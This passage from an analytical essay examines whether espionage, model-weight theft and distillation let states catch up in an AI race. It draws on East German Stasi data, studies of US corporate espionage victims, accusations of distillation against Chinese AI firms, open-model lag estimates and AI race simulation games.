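The atomic bomb is a single case, and nobody can observe what would have happened without Fuchs. East Germany provides better statistics. The Stasi, its security ministry, kept a database of the information its informants abroad sent home, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used these records to estimate what industrial espionage was worth between 1970 and 1989. They analysed 151,627 items on 16 sectors of the economy, according to the American Economic Association's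 summary of the study, *Stealing trade secrets* (2020).

The two economists used the keywords attached to each item to match it to an industry. For each industry in both countries, they calculated total factor productivity, or how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They then tested whether East Germany caught up faster in the industries about which the Stasi had recently received more information.

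Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, East German productivity at the end of the Cold War would have been 13.3 per cent lower relative to West Germany's. The American Economic Association's summary puts the total return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. Their earlier working paper (2017) estimated a productivity effect of only about 6 per cent, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method.

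Spies may have collected more in industries where there was more to steal, or where the government already expected to fall behind. To check for this, Glitz and Meyersson's working paper looked separately at informants who were active from the start of the period, and at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger estimates than the main one. The flow of stolen information also had no clear relation to West Germany's productivity lead over 18 other countries that had not received it.

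Even a successful espionage programme left most of the productivity gap in place. In the working paper's figures, West German industry was 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989. In computers and electronics, the Stasi's main target, espionage slowed East Germany's decline relative to the West but did not reverse it. The ratio in that sector rose from 4.8 in 1972 to 5.2 in 1989, and would have reached about 6.6 without espionage.

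Copying also took time to raise productivity. Glitz and Meyersson compared the information from one three-year period with productivity growth over the next three years, because they did not expect factories to use new knowledge within a year. When they used yearly data instead, the effect was about a third smaller.

East Germany benefited most in industries where it was already close to the West German level. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap, the estimated effect of each item was about 12 times as large as in the quarter with the largest gap, where it was not statistically significant. Engineers could apparently use what the spies sent them only if they already nearly understood the technology. If AI works the same way, a state that already trains good models will gain much more from a rival's algorithmic secrets than a state that trains none.

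Most of the benefit from the Stasi's spying came from a few items. The Stasi graded about 40 per cent of what it received and rated only 2.8 per cent of the graded items very valuable, but these had a far larger effect on productivity than the rest. A file of model weights would belong in this small group, since it contains the whole result of the victim's work.

Espionage made East Germany do less research of its own. In the working paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information lowered an industry's later patent applications by about half the East German average. This lost research cancelled roughly a quarter of the productivity gain espionage would otherwise have brought. A state that relies on stolen models could also come to do less research of its own, which would leave it weaker if its victim ever stopped the thefts.

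The programme itself was cheap. The last head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service testified that its yearly operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. Even the working paper's lower estimate of the benefit is in the billions. The assumption that copying costs the thief little is therefore reasonable if it covers only the theft, not the factories and engineers needed to use what was stolen.

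### Whether victims keep what they had

East German espionage had no measurable effect on West German productivity, as one would expect if the victim of copying loses nothing. But firms in the two countries sold mostly in separate markets, so the thief could not take the victim's customers.

American companies have fared worse. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) followed the victims of 164 publicly disclosed incidents of espionage, four fifths of which benefited China. The companies' revenue and research spending fell by about 40 per cent within five years, and the effects lasted up to a decade.

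To check whether the theft caused this decline, Kao and Tadepalli looked at companies where the thief had failed. For example, a technical director at the paint maker Valspar copied trade secrets onto a portable drive but was arrested before the drive could reach a competitor. Companies in this group suffered no such decline.

Whole industries suffered as well. American exports in the targeted sectors fell by 60 per cent over ten years. Chinese exports in those sectors fell at first and then recovered, with no net gain, and world exports fell by 10 per cent. On this evidence, the victims lost a great deal and the thieves gained little, which is roughly the reverse of the models' assumption.

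The disclosed incidents may not be typical, since companies never notice some thefts and may keep quiet about others. Losses were largest in industries that spend little on research, where a stolen technology stays useful for longer. AI developers spend heavily on research and replace their models often, so they would probably lose less from a single theft.

Kao and Tadepalli interpret the drop in research spending as a sign that tougher competition discourages innovation. That would support the view that theft slows a race. However, revenue fell by about the same proportion, so the companies may have had less money to spend.

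If victims lose something, copying lies between the pure copying and the seizure of the earlier examples. Suppose that the victim loses a fraction f of every unit that the thief copies. The thief then has r + k units and the total is R + k − fk, so the thief becomes predominant when

k > (R − 2r) / (1 + f).

With f equal to 0, this is the condition for copying, and with f equal to 1 it is the condition for seizure.

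These losses also make it possible for a thief to become predominant. In the division (60, 25, 15), suppose that B copies all 35 units of A's lead and that A loses half as much, or 17.5 units, as customers switch to B. The division becomes (42.5, 60, 15), and B's 60 units exceed the 57.5 that A and C hold together. In this example, B becomes predominant whenever f, A's loss as a share of B's gain, is above three sevenths, or about 43 per cent.

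The 40 per cent fall in revenue measures the sales of individual companies. It is not an estimate of f, because a state has many sources of power besides one company's income. But if a thief has enough chips to serve the victim's market, the victim's loss could matter as much to the balance of power as the thief's gain.

### Why stolen blueprints are often not enough

Some political scientists doubt that theft can shift military power much. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying is worthwhile only if the imitator can easily acquire the necessary industry and the innovator's know-how spreads easily. Both conditions were common a century ago. Japan's navy relied mostly on British-made warships in 1905, but by 1912–13 Japan was commissioning battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

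Weapons have since become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The software in American fighters grew from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. Each added part can interfere with others, and a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre can ruin an engine. Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such problems exists only in the experience of thousands of engineers.

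Gilli and Gilli compare two rising powers. Imperial Germany quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleship, although conditions for copying were poor. China had trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite help from foreign investment, trade and extensive cyber espionage. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and that its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. China has since equipped its own stealth fighter, the J-20, with Chinese engines, so the technology's complexity only delayed China.

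Even the original maker can lose know-how of this kind. In the Washington Post article *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?*, Gilli and Gilli describe how the United States tried to refurbish nuclear warheads and found it could no longer make a material called Fogbank. The people who knew how had retired or moved on without leaving full records, and reproducing the material took more than a decade and $69 million. Gilli and Gilli also conclude that stolen data helps most when the thief is "almost there", which matches the East German results.

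The argument applies less well to simpler weapons. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) gives cruise and ballistic missiles as examples, which many industrialised countries can produce.

It also applies less well to model weights. Someone who steals a blueprint still has to build the product, whereas a file of weights is the finished model. The Soviet Union also obtained a finished product when American B-29 bombers made emergency landings on its territory in 1944, but it did not fly a copy until 1947 because its factories had to reproduce every part. Anyone can duplicate weights in minutes, and the duplicate has no manufacturing defects.

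People could run LLaMA, a language model leaked in 2023, without Meta's experience in training models. Meta offered the weights to researchers that February, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. A week later, an independent programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. A thief with a secret frontier model would have a harder task, because LLaMA was much smaller than today's leading models and Meta had published a paper and code explaining how to use it.

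Gilli and Gilli's argument still applies to what the thief does after the theft. Training a successor to the stolen model requires know-how that is spread across many people, much of it unwritten. Advanced chips are among the hardest products to copy. A thief that wants the model to guide aircraft or ships must also fit a complex new part into a complex weapon. Theft could therefore let a state match its victim in writing software or analysing intelligence long before it could match it in building weapons.

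### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights

No government or leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights as of early December 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* had found no confirmed case a year earlier, and the main accusations since then concern distillation. In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the most detailed accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It describes companies that queried American models through disguised accounts, which gave them the models' answers but not the weights.

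The evidence of attempts to steal secrets is firmer. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

No theft of frontier model weights has been confirmed, though some may have gone unnoticed or unreported. Every estimate of what stolen weights would do for a state therefore relies on comparisons with other kinds of copying.

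### The accusations of distillation

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, is the form of AI copying with the most public evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity.

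The think tank CNAS explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a developer can train its model to imitate a stronger model's solutions or the reasoning behind them. It can also have the stronger model remove errors from training data or grade the weaker model's attempts at difficult problems. All of this uses the American companies' chips, which leaves the Chinese developers' scarcer chips free for other work.

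This kind of copying can quickly follow a new release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Collecting the answers and training on them takes longer, so the copier gains more gradually than it would from stolen weights.

The September advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government likely knows about it.

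The NSA, CISA and FBI write that the companies achieve "significantly shorter" development times and spend less on training, but they do not estimate either saving. The only sum they discuss is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek quoted as a training cost. They call it misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation, but they do not say what that cost was.

Some details of the advisory are also hard to reconcile. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Their list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. The companies' own reports from February support the main accusation, but these problems are a reason for caution about what each company took and when.

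The volume of copying was large, but some descriptions exaggerate it. CNAS cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to train its R1 model to imitate worked solutions. CNAS writes that the extracted tokens, even divided among three companies, would exceed this by orders of magnitude. An equal division gives each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times as many as DeepSeek used. MiniMax had most of the exchanges, so the other two companies would have had considerably fewer tokens than an equal share.

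China denies the accusations. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance. China's Commerce Ministry had responded to an earlier accusation about Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model of July 2026. According to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

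The accusations also divided American technology companies, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). A developer of leading models wants to keep competitors from copying them, while a cloud company can profit from offering every popular model. CNAS notes that the big American cloud providers host models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the companies that Anthropic accused.

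Victims of distillation have a defence that victims of stolen weights lack, because a thief that has the weights no longer needs answers from the victim's model. The agencies advise American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, which would make the copy worse. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios.

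Distillation also spreads ability more widely than a secret theft would. The accused companies have published the weights of many of their models, so other states can use them and other developers can distil them in turn. If C had published its copy in the four-actor example, B and D could have caught up too, and the theft would not have left D exposed. Publication removes the need for skilled spies, though a state still needs chips to benefit.

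### How far Chinese and open models lag

Chinese AI models have been about seven months behind the leading American models on average since 2023, according to Just Security. If copying gives Chinese developers much of their ability, one might expect it to affect the size of this gap.

Recent estimates of how far models with downloadable weights trail closed models depend on the measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He calculated that, as of 3 December, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated a larger gap for cybersecurity alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

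These comparisons leave out models that American companies use internally but have not released, so the true lag is probably longer. A model may also do better on public benchmarks than in practice if its developer concentrated on the skills that benchmarks test.

A steady lag is compatible with almost any amount of copying. Suppose the leader improves by one unit a month and a follower stays seven units, or seven months, behind. The follower must also be improving by one unit a month, but 0.1 units of this could come from copying and 0.9 from its own research, or 0.8 from copying and 0.2 from research.

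The difference would appear only if copying stopped. After a year, the follower that had copied little would be 8.2 units behind, and the one that had copied a lot would be 16.6 behind. Even this test could mislead, because a follower that can no longer copy may do more research. According to the working paper on East Germany, patenting would have risen without espionage and made up for part of the loss.

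Copying can also produce a steady lag by itself. Outsiders cannot distil a model until its developer releases it, and they then need weeks or months to collect its answers and train on them. A follower that relied entirely on distillation would therefore stay a few months behind however many chips it had. Relying on published research or having fewer chips could produce a similar lag.

Distillation may explain the three months between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, since Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot AI and the American agencies accuse only Moonshot AI of copying. The difference could also arise because the two companies put very different amounts of effort into their open models, or because Moonshot AI has better methods.

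The models' strengths and weaknesses do not settle the question either. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, because skills in programming and science may be easier to extract, but the companies may instead have concentrated their limited resources on what customers pay for.

Measuring distillation's contribution directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the Chinese companies' models nor their data, and CNAS estimates that such training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In limited tests on public models, Epoch AI found that distillation clearly improved performance on particular benchmarks. A sizeable contribution is therefore plausible, but nobody outside the companies can say whether it amounts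 to one month of progress or six.

### Theft in simulation games

Nobody has observed states competing over a stolen frontier model, so some researchers have asked people to act out the competition. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, players take the roles of governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Google and Baidu as they race to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. An expert from outside the team conducted structured interviews with the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

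Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in these games. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so no single winner emerged. This is consistent with theft erasing leads, but the facilitators do not report how often theft caused these ties, and teams can also catch up through their own research.

In the games, unlike in the abstract models, players formed blocs along national lines, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China. In Niou and Ordeshook's static model, any actor can ally with any other, so a company in a weak position would look for partners regardless of nationality. The games suggest that nationality limits who will change sides after a theft, although the players may have been acting as they thought their roles required.

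In the games, the bloc that was losing the race often used military action to stop the other from deploying its AI. After running the games, the facilitators were much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. Widespread theft evidently did not reassure the losing side enough to prevent these attacks. Players may have doubted that they could copy the winner's model before the winner used it.

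Games like this can reveal moves that designers and governments had not considered, and show which options people find attractive under pressure. They cannot measure how likely those moves are in reality. The designers decide how easily a theft succeeds and how soon the thief benefits, so players will steal often if the design makes theft work well. The findings also come from the facilitators' memories rather than a count of events, and facilitators may remember thefts better than uneventful rounds. Players face no real consequences for starting a war, so they may take risks that real leaders would avoid.
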